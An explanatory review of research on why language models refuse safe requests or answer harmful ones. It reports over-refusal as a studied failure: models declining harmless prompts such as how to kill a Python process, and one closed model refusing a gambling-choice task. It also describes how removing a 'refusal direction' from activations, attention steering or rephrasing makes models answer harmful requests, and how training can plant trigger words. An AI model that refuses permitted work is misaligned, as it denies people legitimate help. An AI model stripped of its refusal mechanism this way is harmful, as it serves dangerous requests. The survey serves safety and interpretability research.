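# Explaining Refusal Failures in Language Models: Prompt-Level Attribution Compared with Activation Probes

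## Refusal failures and two ways to explain them

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models, which people use as assistants, to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A refusal failure occurs when the model refuses a safe request or answers a harmful one.

In practice, reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo et al., 2025) describes safety teams that rush to patch a newly published exploit and often tighten their filters in ways that make the model refuse more harmless requests. A developer who knows why a particular prompt got the wrong response can make a narrower fix.

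Researchers explain refusal failures in two ways. An input-level explanation identifies which parts or features of a prompt changed the output, and researchers find it by varying the prompt. An internal explanation describes how the output arose from the numbers the model computed along the way, and researchers find it by reading or altering those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces internal work to studies of small networks in the 1980s.

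### The two kinds of failure

Whether a refusal decision is right depends on the request and on the reply. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sort cases into the four groups that result:

| | Model declines | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | correct refusal | failure: harmful compliance |
| Safe request | failure: over-refusal | correct answer |

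Over-refusal is declining a safe request, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running program written in the Python programming language. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model answer a harmful request it would normally decline. Harmful compliance can also happen without a jailbreak, when a user asks plainly and the model answers.

Many refusals have nothing to do with safety. Joad and colleagues include requests that need an ability the model lacks or are too incomplete to answer. Declining these can be correct even though answering would harm nobody, so refusing a prompt labeled "safe" is not always an error.

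To measure refusal, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, scored each reply twice, once by searching for stock phrases of apology and once with a classifier for harmful content. They needed both scores because a model sometimes apologises and then gives the harmful answer, and sometimes uses none of the stock phrases but still gives nothing harmful. Each model tends to open its refusals with the same one or two tokens, so they also estimated the probability of refusal from the probability of those tokens at the start of the reply, without generating the full reply.

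Arditi and colleagues express that estimate as log-odds, the difference between the log-probabilities of two possible answers, such as refusing and complying. Log-odds are zero when the answers are equally likely and positive when refusal is likelier. They also spread out probabilities that crowd together near 0 and 1.

### Three levels of access

The explanations a person can obtain depend on their access to the model. With text-only access, they see only the model's outputs. With log-probability access, they also see the probabilities of a few likely tokens. With weight access, they have the model itself and can inspect every number it computes.

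Most people reach the widely deployed models through an API, which lets a program send prompts and receive replies. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026), a study of when an open model can explain a closed one, reports that most of these APIs return at most a few log-probabilities. The APIs for the Claude and GPT-5 families return none.

With text-only access, a user can still do input-level work, but has to send the same prompt many times and count the refusals. If the true refusal probability is 0.10, 100 repetitions give an estimate with a standard error of 0.03, which is barely enough to tell 0.10 from 0.02. With log-probability access, one call replaces the 100 repetitions, provided that the tokens of interest appear in the short list the provider returns. Internal explanations require access to the weights, which only the owner has if the model is closed.

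### Explanations from the prompt

The simplest input-level method is leave-one-out attribution, which removes one part of the prompt, runs the model again and records the change in output. If X is the full set of parts and h(S) is the refusal probability when the prompt holds only the parts in S, the leave-one-out score of part i is h(X) minus h(X without i). A positive score means that the part raises the refusal probability.

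The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For a prompt, it is a part's average effect on the output over all orders in which the parts could be added. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, give the formula as

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq X\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|X|-|S|-1)!}{|X|!}\,\bigl[h(S\cup\{i\})-h(S)\bigr]$$

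The term in brackets is the effect of adding part i to a prompt that already contains S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Suppose that a researcher splits "How do I kill a Python process?" into two parts, "kill" and "Python process", and finds these refusal probabilities (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Parts present | Refusal probability |
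|---|---|
| neither | 0.02 |
| "kill" alone | 0.60 |
| "Python process" alone | 0.02 |
| both | 0.10 |

Two parts can be added in two orders. Adding "kill" first raises refusal from 0.02 to 0.60 (+0.58), and adding it second raises refusal from 0.02 to 0.10 (+0.08). Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, +0.33. Adding "Python process" first changes nothing, and adding it second lowers refusal from 0.60 to 0.10 (−0.50), so its Shapley value is −0.25.

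Leave-one-out keeps only the last step of each order. It gives "kill" +0.08 and "Python process" −0.50.

The scores differ because the effect of each part depends on the other. "Kill" is alarming by itself but nearly harmless beside "Python process". Leave-one-out measures each part's effect with the other in place, so it is the right score for predicting what would happen to this prompt if a word were removed. Deleting "kill" would make little difference because the context already offsets most of its effect. To divide the total change among the parts, the right score is the Shapley value. The total change is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, which is the sum of the Shapley values, +0.33 and −0.25. The leave-one-out scores add up to −0.42, which does not correspond to any quantity in the table.

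Naudot and colleagues prove that leave-one-out scores need not sum to the total effect. In their example, two parts have an effect only together, so each gets credit for the whole effect and the scores sum to twice the true total. The reverse case matters for refusal. If a prompt contains two alarming words that would each trigger a refusal alone, removing one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

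The scores also depend on whether they are computed from probabilities or log-odds. In log-odds, the leave-one-out scores in the example become about +1.7 and −2.6, and the Shapley values about +3.0 and −1.3. The signs stay the same, but "kill" no longer looks six times weaker than "Python process" under leave-one-out, because the small rise in probability from 0.02 to 0.10 multiplies the odds by more than five.

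Computing exact Shapley values for a prompt with 20 parts requires evaluating 1,048,576 subsets, while leave-one-out needs 21 runs. Naudot and colleagues describe a compromise that computes Shapley values within a window sliding along the prompt, but these values are no longer guaranteed to add up to the whole prompt's effect. Randomly sampling the model's responses also breaks this guarantee, because two evaluations of the same subset can differ and then fail to cancel in the sum. Storing and reusing the first result for each subset makes the terms cancel again, but it doesn't remove the noise, and an unrepresentative result affects every term that uses it. The values also depend on the baseline, which for Naudot and colleagues is the model's response to an empty prompt.

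Both methods delete text, which can leave something no user would type, such as "How do I a Python process?" The model may react to the broken grammar. A counterfactual edit avoids this by replacing part of the prompt with something that fits, intended to change only one property. Changing "kill" to "stop" keeps the meaning of the question, so if refusals disappear, the wording caused them. Keeping "kill" and changing "a Python process" to "the weeds in a driveway" tests whether any harmless object reduces refusals or only software does. However, a person has to choose the replacement, and it usually changes more than one property.

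### Explanations from activations

An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token position. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each of these vectors has 2,304 entries. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the total after the last layer determines the next token.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "harmful", from activations. The simplest probe is a single direction w, which scores an activation h by the dot product w·h. Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. High accuracy alone proves little, because a flexible classifier with thousands of inputs can fit almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang argued in 2019 for comparing a probe with a baseline that controls for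 the probe's capacity, and *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) follows this rule in a study of refusal.

A direction does not have to come from training a classifier. Arditi and colleagues collected activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r=\text{mean}(h\mid\text{harmful})-\text{mean}(h\mid\text{harmless})$$

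They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction, then chose the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate prompts with the least effect on other behaviour. The result is called a refusal direction because a model's tendency to refuse rises or falls along it in activation space.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction causes refusal by using activation interventions, which add, remove or swap activations during a run to see whether they cause the output. When they added the direction, models refused harmless instructions. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the component along the direction, models answered harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. They reported this pattern in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

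The effect varied by model. On harmless validation prompts, adding the direction raised the average refusal log-odds to 7.7 in Llama 3 8B (near-certain refusal) but only to 0.1 in Llama 3 70B (close to even odds). Arditi and colleagues also left open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger". Their method does not separate these possibilities, because the harmful prompts were also the ones the models refused. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same subtraction but compares refused prompts with non-refused ones, which ties the direction to behaviour. *HARC* (2026), following earlier work, reads a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction to separate it from the refusal direction.

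Later work has revised the claim that there is one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found cones of directions, where a cone is the set of all combinations of a few basis directions with non-negative weights. Cones of up to five dimensions controlled refusal in every model they tested. They also showed that perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because removing one early in the network weakened the other in later layers. When they searched only for directions that did not affect each other at any layer, they still found several that affected refusal. They used the same target replies in all their searches, so the separate directions may not correspond to separate reasons for refusing.

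Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, missing information and over-refusal itself. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, each one raised refusal to at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of safe ones. Rates this close to 100% would hide most differences, but adding smaller amounts produced the same trade-off, with refusal rising a little more slowly for the categories unrelated to safety. The directions differed mainly in the style of the refusal, from moral judgment to plain confusion.

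Removing the safety direction had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues did this, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. The conclusion from the original experiment therefore needs narrowing. One direction is often enough to switch safety refusals on or off, but it does not account for every refusal, and other directions can also work as the switch.

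Sparse autoencoders offer a finer breakdown. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. Each entry corresponds to one feature, which has its own direction in activation space and often a readable meaning. Joad and colleagues looked for features that fired more often on correctly refused harmful prompts than on correctly answered safe ones. Some recurred across many of the 11 categories, while others were specific to one style or topic. The shared features would explain why adding such different directions has such similar effects.

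The readable meanings may be unreliable. Prakash and colleagues searched two models for features that affect refusal and looked up machine-written descriptions of them. Some descriptions mentioned harm or violence, but most concerned programming constructs and punctuation. The researchers could not tell whether those features do something more general than refusal or the descriptions are poor.

### Reading an activation and changing the output

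A probe shows that information is present in an activation, but not that the model uses it to produce its reply. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model still often made up an answer. A difference-of-means direction separated the groups just as well, but adding it made the model decline less often and fabricate more.

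Galeone and colleagues also built a detection direction from the output weights of cautious and confident opening words, and compared it with one built from the weights of refusing and complying words. The angle between them was about 83 degrees. This angle is weaker evidence than the failed intervention. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular by chance, and Galeone and colleagues found that the angle does not predict how easily a behaviour responds to intervention.

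The mismatch is also common outside refusal. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared detection with steering, which means adding a direction to change behaviour. They used a graded series of directions, from the best statistical discriminator to the plain difference of means, and held side effects on unrelated text equal. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering favoured directions closer to the difference of means than detection did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They did not test refusal.

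A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose two classes of prompts differ on average by (1, 1), and within each class the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. The best linear discriminator divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, so it gives the noisier second coordinate less weight and points along (1, 1/9). Adding that direction to an activation moves the second coordinate only a ninth as far as the first, although the classes differ equally in both. A good intervention may need to move the second coordinate further, even though its noise makes it less useful for detection.

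Trained probes can also pick up patterns that have little effect on the model's later computation. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions with large downstream effects lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4% and improved steering by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma.

Interventions are better evidence of cause, but a large added vector may push the model into a state that no prompt would produce. Wollschläger and colleagues tested one of their independent directions and found that changing the prompt could shift the model's activations along it. A comparison with random vectors of the same size is also necessary, because adding a large enough vector in any direction changes the model's behavior.

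Removal can also mislead in the opposite way. Prakash and colleagues found that many of the features they had identified as necessary, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts in question. They propose that these features switch on when others are removed and take over their function. If so, a researcher who removes one feature and sees no change cannot conclude that it was doing nothing.

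### How an edit reaches the output

The two families of explanation meet at the model's last layer, where a short derivation from Chlenski and colleagues connects them. Let z be the final activation at the position where the reply begins. The model holds an output vector u for every token, and the raw score of a token is the dot product z·u. To turn scores into log-probabilities, the model subtracts the same constant C from all of them:

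$$\log P(t)=z\cdot u_t-C$$

Now take one token that opens a refusal, with vector u₊, and one that opens a compliant answer, with vector u₋. Subtracting their log-probabilities cancels C and leaves the log-odds ℓ:

$$\ell=z\cdot u_+-z\cdot u_-=z\cdot v,\qquad v=u_+-u_-$$

The log-odds ℓ are a projection of the activation z on the readout direction v. Someone with log-probability access can measure ℓ without seeing z or v, as long as the provider lists both tokens' log-probabilities.

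Suppose next that an edit to the prompt changes the final activation from z to z′, and write Δz for z′ − z. The change in log-odds is

$$\Delta\ell=\Delta z\cdot v=\|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between Δz and v. When the edit is a deletion, the leave-one-out score is this number with its sign reversed. A Shapley value on the log-odds scale is an average of such changes, so it too is a projection on v.

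Suppose v = (1, 0) and an edit moves the activation by (0.3, 4). This is a distance of about 4, but the log-odds of refusal rise by only 0.3. If the refusal probability was 0.10 before the edit, it is 0.13 afterwards. A move of the same length along v would have raised it to about 0.86. A large internal change can therefore have little effect on behaviour. For this choice between two tokens, an input-level method measures only the part of the change along v, though the rest may alter the odds of other tokens.

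Lopsided cases like this one are normal. In the yes-or-no questions that Chlenski and colleagues studied, most cosines between Δz and v were near zero, and the largest were around 0.4.

The identity is exact when the log-odds compare two single tokens and z is the activation after the model has rescaled it to a standard length. The shortcut of Arditi and colleagues compares a set of refusal tokens with the rest of the vocabulary, so their log-odds are only roughly linear in z. A change perpendicular to v before rescaling can still shift the log-odds by altering the scale. Chlenski and colleagues put this contribution at 6% to 16% of the direct one.

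The readout direction v also differs from the refusal direction r. It comes from the output weights of two tokens and applies at the end of the network, as does the refusal direction that Galeone and colleagues read from output weights. Arditi and colleagues computed r from average activations and excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction there might only block a word such as "I". Many layers lie between the one that supplies r and the final activation z, and they transform the signal non-linearly. An edit that moves a middle layer's activation far along r may or may not move z along v, and the only way to find out is to measure both.

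## Safe requests refused because of a trigger word

The simplest explanation of over-refusal is that one alarming word triggers it. If so, an input-level method should be able to find the word, and changing it should make the model answer. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tried both steps using XSB, a benchmark of 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts that language models drafted and people filtered and corrected.

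The safe prompts only sound dangerous. One asks how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights, and another asks for a Spanish translation of "How to make a bomb". Many unsafe prompts are nearly identical to safe ones but change one detail, such as replacing the lights with a person. Yuan and colleagues also marked the words in each prompt that might cause a refusal.

Trigger words alone don't easily explain the refusal rates of four open models. None of them refused any of the 25 safe requests for definitions and basic facts, including one about the chemical composition of sarin gas. Yet Qwen2-VL, a model for text and images, refused 48% of the questions about historical events such as the Srebrenica massacre. DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model, refused 64% of the questions about private details of fictional characters. One of these questions, about Harry Potter's social security number,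 contains no violent word, and declining it is arguably correct because no true answer exists.

Overall, DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused about 4% of the safe prompts and Qwen2-VL about 27%. (The paper's text puts Qwen2-VL at 57.2%, but its breakdown by prompt type supports the lower figure.)

### Finding the word

Yuan and colleagues ran three attribution methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and compared the words each method highlighted with the marked words. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had an accuracy of 0.82. Integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each token in small steps from a neutral baseline input to the real prompt, scored 0.76. Feature ablation, a form of leave-one-out attribution, scored 0.71.

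Leave-one-out may have come last because some XSB prompts contain several alarming words. One asks about killing a violent neighbor who is planning a mass shooting. If each of several words would trigger a refusal alone, leave-one-out gives each one little credit, because removing it leaves the others in place. Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines accuracy only as a token-level match and gives no chance baseline. For a ten-token prompt with one marked word, a method that highlights nothing gets nine tokens right and scores 0.90 if every token counts, while a random guess scores 0.10 if only the top-ranked token counts. The sample may also be small, since Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.4% of the safe prompts. If Yuan and colleagues scored only those, each figure is based on fewer than 30 prompts.

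A deeper problem is that the marked words record what people expected to cause a refusal, so a fixed list of alarming words could match them well without anyone running the model. Agreement with annotators therefore measures an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates plausibility from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output.

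Removal tests come closer to measuring faithfulness. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, describes two. If p(x) is the probability of refusal for prompt x, and R is the set of highlighted words, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(R)$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that caused a refusal should make refusal less likely. Sufficiency should be near zero, because those words alone should produce about the same refusal probability as the whole prompt.

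In the earlier example, "How do I kill a Python process?", an annotator would surely mark "kill". The word's comprehensiveness is only 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, and its sufficiency is 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50, because the rest of the prompt offsets most of its effect. XSB's scoring would still count "kill" as a correct answer.

Single words cause some over-refusals. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested the effect of replacing one suspect word in a refused safe prompt with a harmless synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an inert word changed them by at most 2 points.

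### Changing the prompt or the model's attention

Yuan and colleagues then used the words that SHAP had found to reduce over-refusal in four Llama models. They tried three methods:

- telling the model to ignore the word;
- having a language model rephrase the request;
- attention steering, which reduces the weight the model gives the word while processing the prompt and also slightly lowers some output scores.

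Their results for two of the models were as follows:

| Share of prompts answered (%) | No change | Ignore the word | Rephrase | Attention steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, safe | 91.6 | 93.0 | 98.7 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe | 68.5 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, safe | 86.8 | 92.1 | 97.5 | 96.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, unsafe | 28.5 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 44.0 |

All three methods increased compliance with both safe and unsafe prompts. In all four models, rephrasing led to more answers to safe prompts and fewer answers to unsafe ones than attention steering did. In Llama 2 13B, attention steering cut refusals of safe prompts from 13.2% to 3.6%, but it also cut refusals of unsafe prompts from 71.5% to 56.0%. With rephrasing, the model still refused 68.0% of unsafe prompts.

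Llama 3.1 8B answered more than two thirds of the unsafe prompts before rephrasing, so it had few correct refusals to lose. Rephrasing added only 1.5 points of unsafe compliance, which makes it look like the safest model to adjust, but this small increase is weak evidence of how rephrasing would affect a stricter model.

The percentages also make it unclear which prompts Yuan and colleagues used. Llama 3 8B initially answered 88.4% of the safe prompts, which is exactly 221 of 250 but would be 300.56 of XSB's 340. All the "no change" and attention-steering figures fit totals of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. According to Inspect Evals' *XSTest*, a page in a public library of AI tests, those are the sizes of XSTest, the older benchmark that XSB extends. The 98.7% for rephrasing fits neither benchmark as a single run. It could be an average of several runs, but if it came from a different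 set of prompts, the rise from 91.6% to 98.7% is not a like-for-like comparison.

Even a clean gain would not prove that SHAP had identified the words that caused the refusals. Rephrasing changes many words at once, and a language model asked to reword a question might drop the alarming ones without being told which they are. Testing the diagnosis would require repeating the procedure with randomly chosen words, and Yuan and colleagues report no such comparison.

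They describe their methods as needing no access to the model's parameters. This is true of the two that edit the prompt, but attention steering changes the model's computation, so only someone running the model can use it. Integrated gradients also needs the weights, because it relies on gradients inside the network.

SHAP can work from outputs alone, but it needs many model calls when those outputs are only text. At 100 calls per subset of words, exact Shapley values for a ten-word prompt would take 102,400 calls, compared with 1,100 for leave-one-out. SHAP reduces the number by sampling subsets, which makes its estimates less precise.

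### Closed models and other model families

Yuan and colleagues tested no closed models, and newer closed models rarely fail on this kind of prompt. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on thousands of benign prompts from existing over-refusal benchmarks and found the older benchmarks close to saturated. AIMS's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, also lists XSTest as saturated. Jordan logged some blocked requests separately because the provider's own classifier had blocked them, so no explanation of the chat model itself could account for those blocks.

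Closed models still refuse some safe requests, however. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a test in which models chose between a sure payoff and a gamble. In one version, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure payoff came first. Two earlier Anthropic models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, never refused. Swapping the options leaves the words the same, so a list of trigger words could not explain the difference. The researchers could not investigate further because the safety filter returned a refusal code without a reason.

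The widest search for trigger words, *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (Pu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), covers 25 models, including two closed ones, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Pu and colleagues first recorded which of 30,000 prompts each model refused. For each model, they then trained a small classifier, based on the language model DeBERTa, to predict those refusals. They scored each word by applying integrated gradients to the classifier, then divided the score by the word's frequency in English. GPT-4o mini wrote new harmless prompts around the three highest-scoring words. They repeated this process to produce 450,000 prompts, which they sent to the original models to measure refusals.

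Gemma models refused the most, followed by Phi models, and the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters refused the least. Refusals fell with model size in the Llama family but rose in the Gemma and Qwen families. Models from the same family tended to have similar triggers. Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to "sneak" and the word fragment "ians", while the triggers for Llama models were more varied. Words about theft or insults ranked high among the triggers in several families.

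Unlike the refusal rates, the trigger words describe the classifiers rather than the real models. All 25 classifiers started from the same DeBERTa model and were trained on the same prompts, some from a hate-speech dataset, so some of the shared triggers may come from that model or those prompts. The frequency adjustment also favors rare words. If two words have the same original score but one is a hundred times rarer, the rarer word's adjusted score is a hundred times higher. To confirm that "sneak" is a trigger for Gemma, someone would have to swap it for another word in prompts that Gemma refuses.

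### How training creates triggers

Neither study can show why a word would trigger a refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in safety training data, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. One such request is for help making a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers. Most of its wording is harmless, including "can you help me" and "create a video". A model trained to refuse the whole request may learn to refuse the harmless parts too.

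Xue and colleagues call these harmless leftovers refusal triggers. To extract them, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request with only the harmful content removed. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about legally retrieving documents from an office cabinet. These triggers are whole sentences, often with no alarming word. If they do cause refusals, a method that correctly identified "create a video" as the cause would be marked wrong under annotations like those in XSB.

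Xue and colleagues then trained a version of Llama 3 8B that had answered most harmful requests. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the extracted triggers. After training on harmful requests only, it refused 100%, but it also refused 96.4% of versions rewritten to be very different, so it may have been refusing almost everything. A mixture that gave 80% of the weight to ordinary, harmless examples was more informative. After training on it, the model refused less often as the requests moved further from the training data: 71.4% of the triggers, 64.3% of versions with one element dropped and 45.4% of the most distant versions.

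Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested where trigger words come from more directly, by creating them through training. Their data had 256 harmful requests, with answers that explained why each request was dangerous but contained no stock refusal phrase. In one version, they added a phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" only to the roughly 51 answers to requests containing "shoot". They made similar versions for "kill", "drug", "money" and "steal". They then trained a separate model on each version and gave it 50 safe prompts per keyword.

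Each of the five planted models answered fewer of the safe prompts matching its own keyword than any of the other four did. The "shoot" model answered 72% of its matching prompts, while the others answered 88% to 90% of them. For "kill", the closest other model answered only two more prompts out of 50, but the pattern held for all five words, which is good evidence that training can turn an ordinary word into a trigger.

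Kim and Kim also compared token-removal scores after different kinds of training. When every safety answer in the training data included the refusal phrase, Llama 3.1 8B depended mainly on an alarming word in 48 of 79 safe prompts. When the training answers contained only the explanation, this happened in none of the 79, so no fixed list of trigger words could be right for both versions of the model.

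### Refused requests in hidden-state space

Xue and colleagues also examined the triggers in a model's activations. They gave a version of Llama 2 trained only on refusals harmless requests from Koala, a collection of ordinary chat prompts. For each request, they compared the activation at the last token with those of the extracted triggers, averaging the cosine similarity over the 15th and later layers. Refused requests were closer to their nearest triggers than answered requests were, whether the comparison used the nearest 5, 10, 15 or 20 triggers.

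They interpret this closeness as the reason for the refusals, but it could also be a result of them. By the middle layers, an activation may already carry a signal to refuse. Suppose two unrelated requests have activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0. If a refusal signal adds 2 to the third coordinate of each, the activations become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and their similarity rises to 0.8 even though the requests' content is no more alike. Measuring similarity in earlier layers, or in the model before safety training, would help distinguish the two explanations.

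The hidden-state result implies that a request should be at risk of refusal if it resembles the harmless examples in the safety data, even if none of its words are alarming. A list of words cannot predict these refusals. A model's owner could use this prediction to look for likely over-refusals before users report them.

### Retraining on the diagnosis

The diagnosis also suggests fixing the problem by teaching the model to answer the triggers. Developers often mix ordinary instructions into safety training so that the model stays helpful. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 such examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 248 built from the extracted triggers, and tested this in four settings. The table averages their individual results over five sets of safe prompts and three sets of harmful ones, because the paper's summary scores do not follow a consistent formula.

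| Model and type of training | Safe prompts refused (%): before / Alpaca / triggers | Harmful prompts answered (%): before / Alpaca / triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | 6.5 / 89.6 / 28.5 | 83.4 / 0.5 / 4.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuning | 3.9 / 67.5 / 28.5 | 85.5 / 0.3 / 3.2 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 6.5 / 34.9 / 16.2 | 83.4 / 2.8 / 13.3 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuning with a prefilled start | 13.8 / 57.3 / 22.2 | 48.7 / 7.2 / 12.0 |

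The trigger examples cut over-refusal by more than half in every setting but made the models somewhat less safe. Safety fell most under reinforcement learning, where harmful compliance rose by 10.5 percentage points, from 2.8% to 13.3%. Average over-refusal stayed above its level before safety training in all four settings. It fell below that level on only a few individual benchmarks, although Xue and colleagues present this as the effect of their method. The models still refused more than half of the hardest safe prompts.

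Triggers also cannot easily explain everything that went wrong with Alpaca. After fine-tuning on it, Llama 3 refused 95.8% of a set of grade-school math problems, which have little in common with harmful requests. The comparison with Alpaca therefore involves a model that had become almost unusable. A comparison among the trigger examples themselves shows more convincingly that it matters how closely the safe examples match the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues used versions with one element dropped, refusals of Koala prompts rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, while harmful compliance on one benchmark fell from 8.0% to 3.5%.

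Kim and Kim changed the refusals in the training data instead of adding safe examples. Training Llama 3.1 8B on explanations without the stock refusal phrase raised compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 39% to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Explanations that named the specific danger in each request raised safe compliance to 80%. Starting every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" lowered safe compliance to 44%. A repeated opening seems to make the model rely more on superficial cues, even when the opening has nothing to do with refusal.

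A model's owner could also try to remove over-refusal without retraining, by altering activations. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that the general refusal direction is poorly suited to this. They studied refusals of harmless tasks, such as translating an alarming sentence, in Llama 3.1 8B. The average difference in activations between refused and answered tasks varied from task to task and had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the refusal direction for harmful requests. Removing the general refusal direction cut correct refusals from 68% to 20% and had a smaller effect on over-refusals. Adjusting the activations separately for each task eliminated the over-refusals and preserved more of the correct refusals.

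## Following a word from the prompt to the refusal signal

The synonym test by Zhang and colleagues is part of a larger study that measured how the same words affect both replies and activations. It covers eight open models: five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and Phi-4-mini. The researchers designed their procedures on Qwen3.5 4B and used the other seven models to check the results.

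One experiment added a harm word such as "bomb" to prompts where it had no role. Placing the word at the end of 130 prompts raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. These prompts were harmful requests that the models often answered, so the extra refusals were correct. But they happened for the wrong reason, because the request itself had not changed.

When the researchers asked Qwen3.5 4B in a separate chat which word someone had inserted by accident, it often named the right one. On the prompts where it did so more than 90% of the time, adding that word at the end still raised refusal by 33 points.

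### The crossed design

Comparing activations with and without a harm word would mix several effects, including the effect of adding any word at all. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects in four steps:

1. They took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words. Each pair matched a harm word with a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" with "garden" or "illegal" with "compass".
2. They added each word to the end of each prompt.
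3. They recorded the activations in a late layer at the last two tokens before the reply. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that separates the user's message from the model's answer.
4. For each prompt and pair, they subtracted the neutral word's activation from the harm word's, which gave 2,304 differences at each token.

They then split each difference D, for prompt p and word pair w, into four parts:

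$$D_{pw}=h^{\text{harm}}_{pw}-h^{\text{neutral}}_{pw}=\mu+A_p+B_w+I_{pw}$$

Here μ is the average of all the differences. A is how far a prompt's average departs from μ, B is the same for a word pair, and I is the interaction, which is whatever remains. An example with single numbers in place of vectors (the values are invented) shows how this works:

| | "bomb" / "garden" | "illegal" / "compass" | Average |
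|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The shared part μ is 4. Prompt 1 and the "bomb" pair are each 1 above it, so the expected value for that combination is 6. The actual value is 7, which leaves an interaction of +1.

In Qwen3.5 4B, the shared part made up 30% of the squared size of the differences at the first of the two tokens, the prompt part 32%, the word part 15% and the interaction 23%. For 21 of the 24 harm words, the average shift had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.96 with the shared part. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effects on refusal.

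The shared part contains whatever the harm words have in common that their neutral partners lack. This could be a general unpleasantness unrelated to refusal, so Zhang and colleagues checked the direction against the model's replies. They split the prompts and the words into four groups each, computed the direction from three groups of each, and tested it only on combinations where both the prompt and the word were new. In 95% of these combinations, the harm word moved the activation the expected way.

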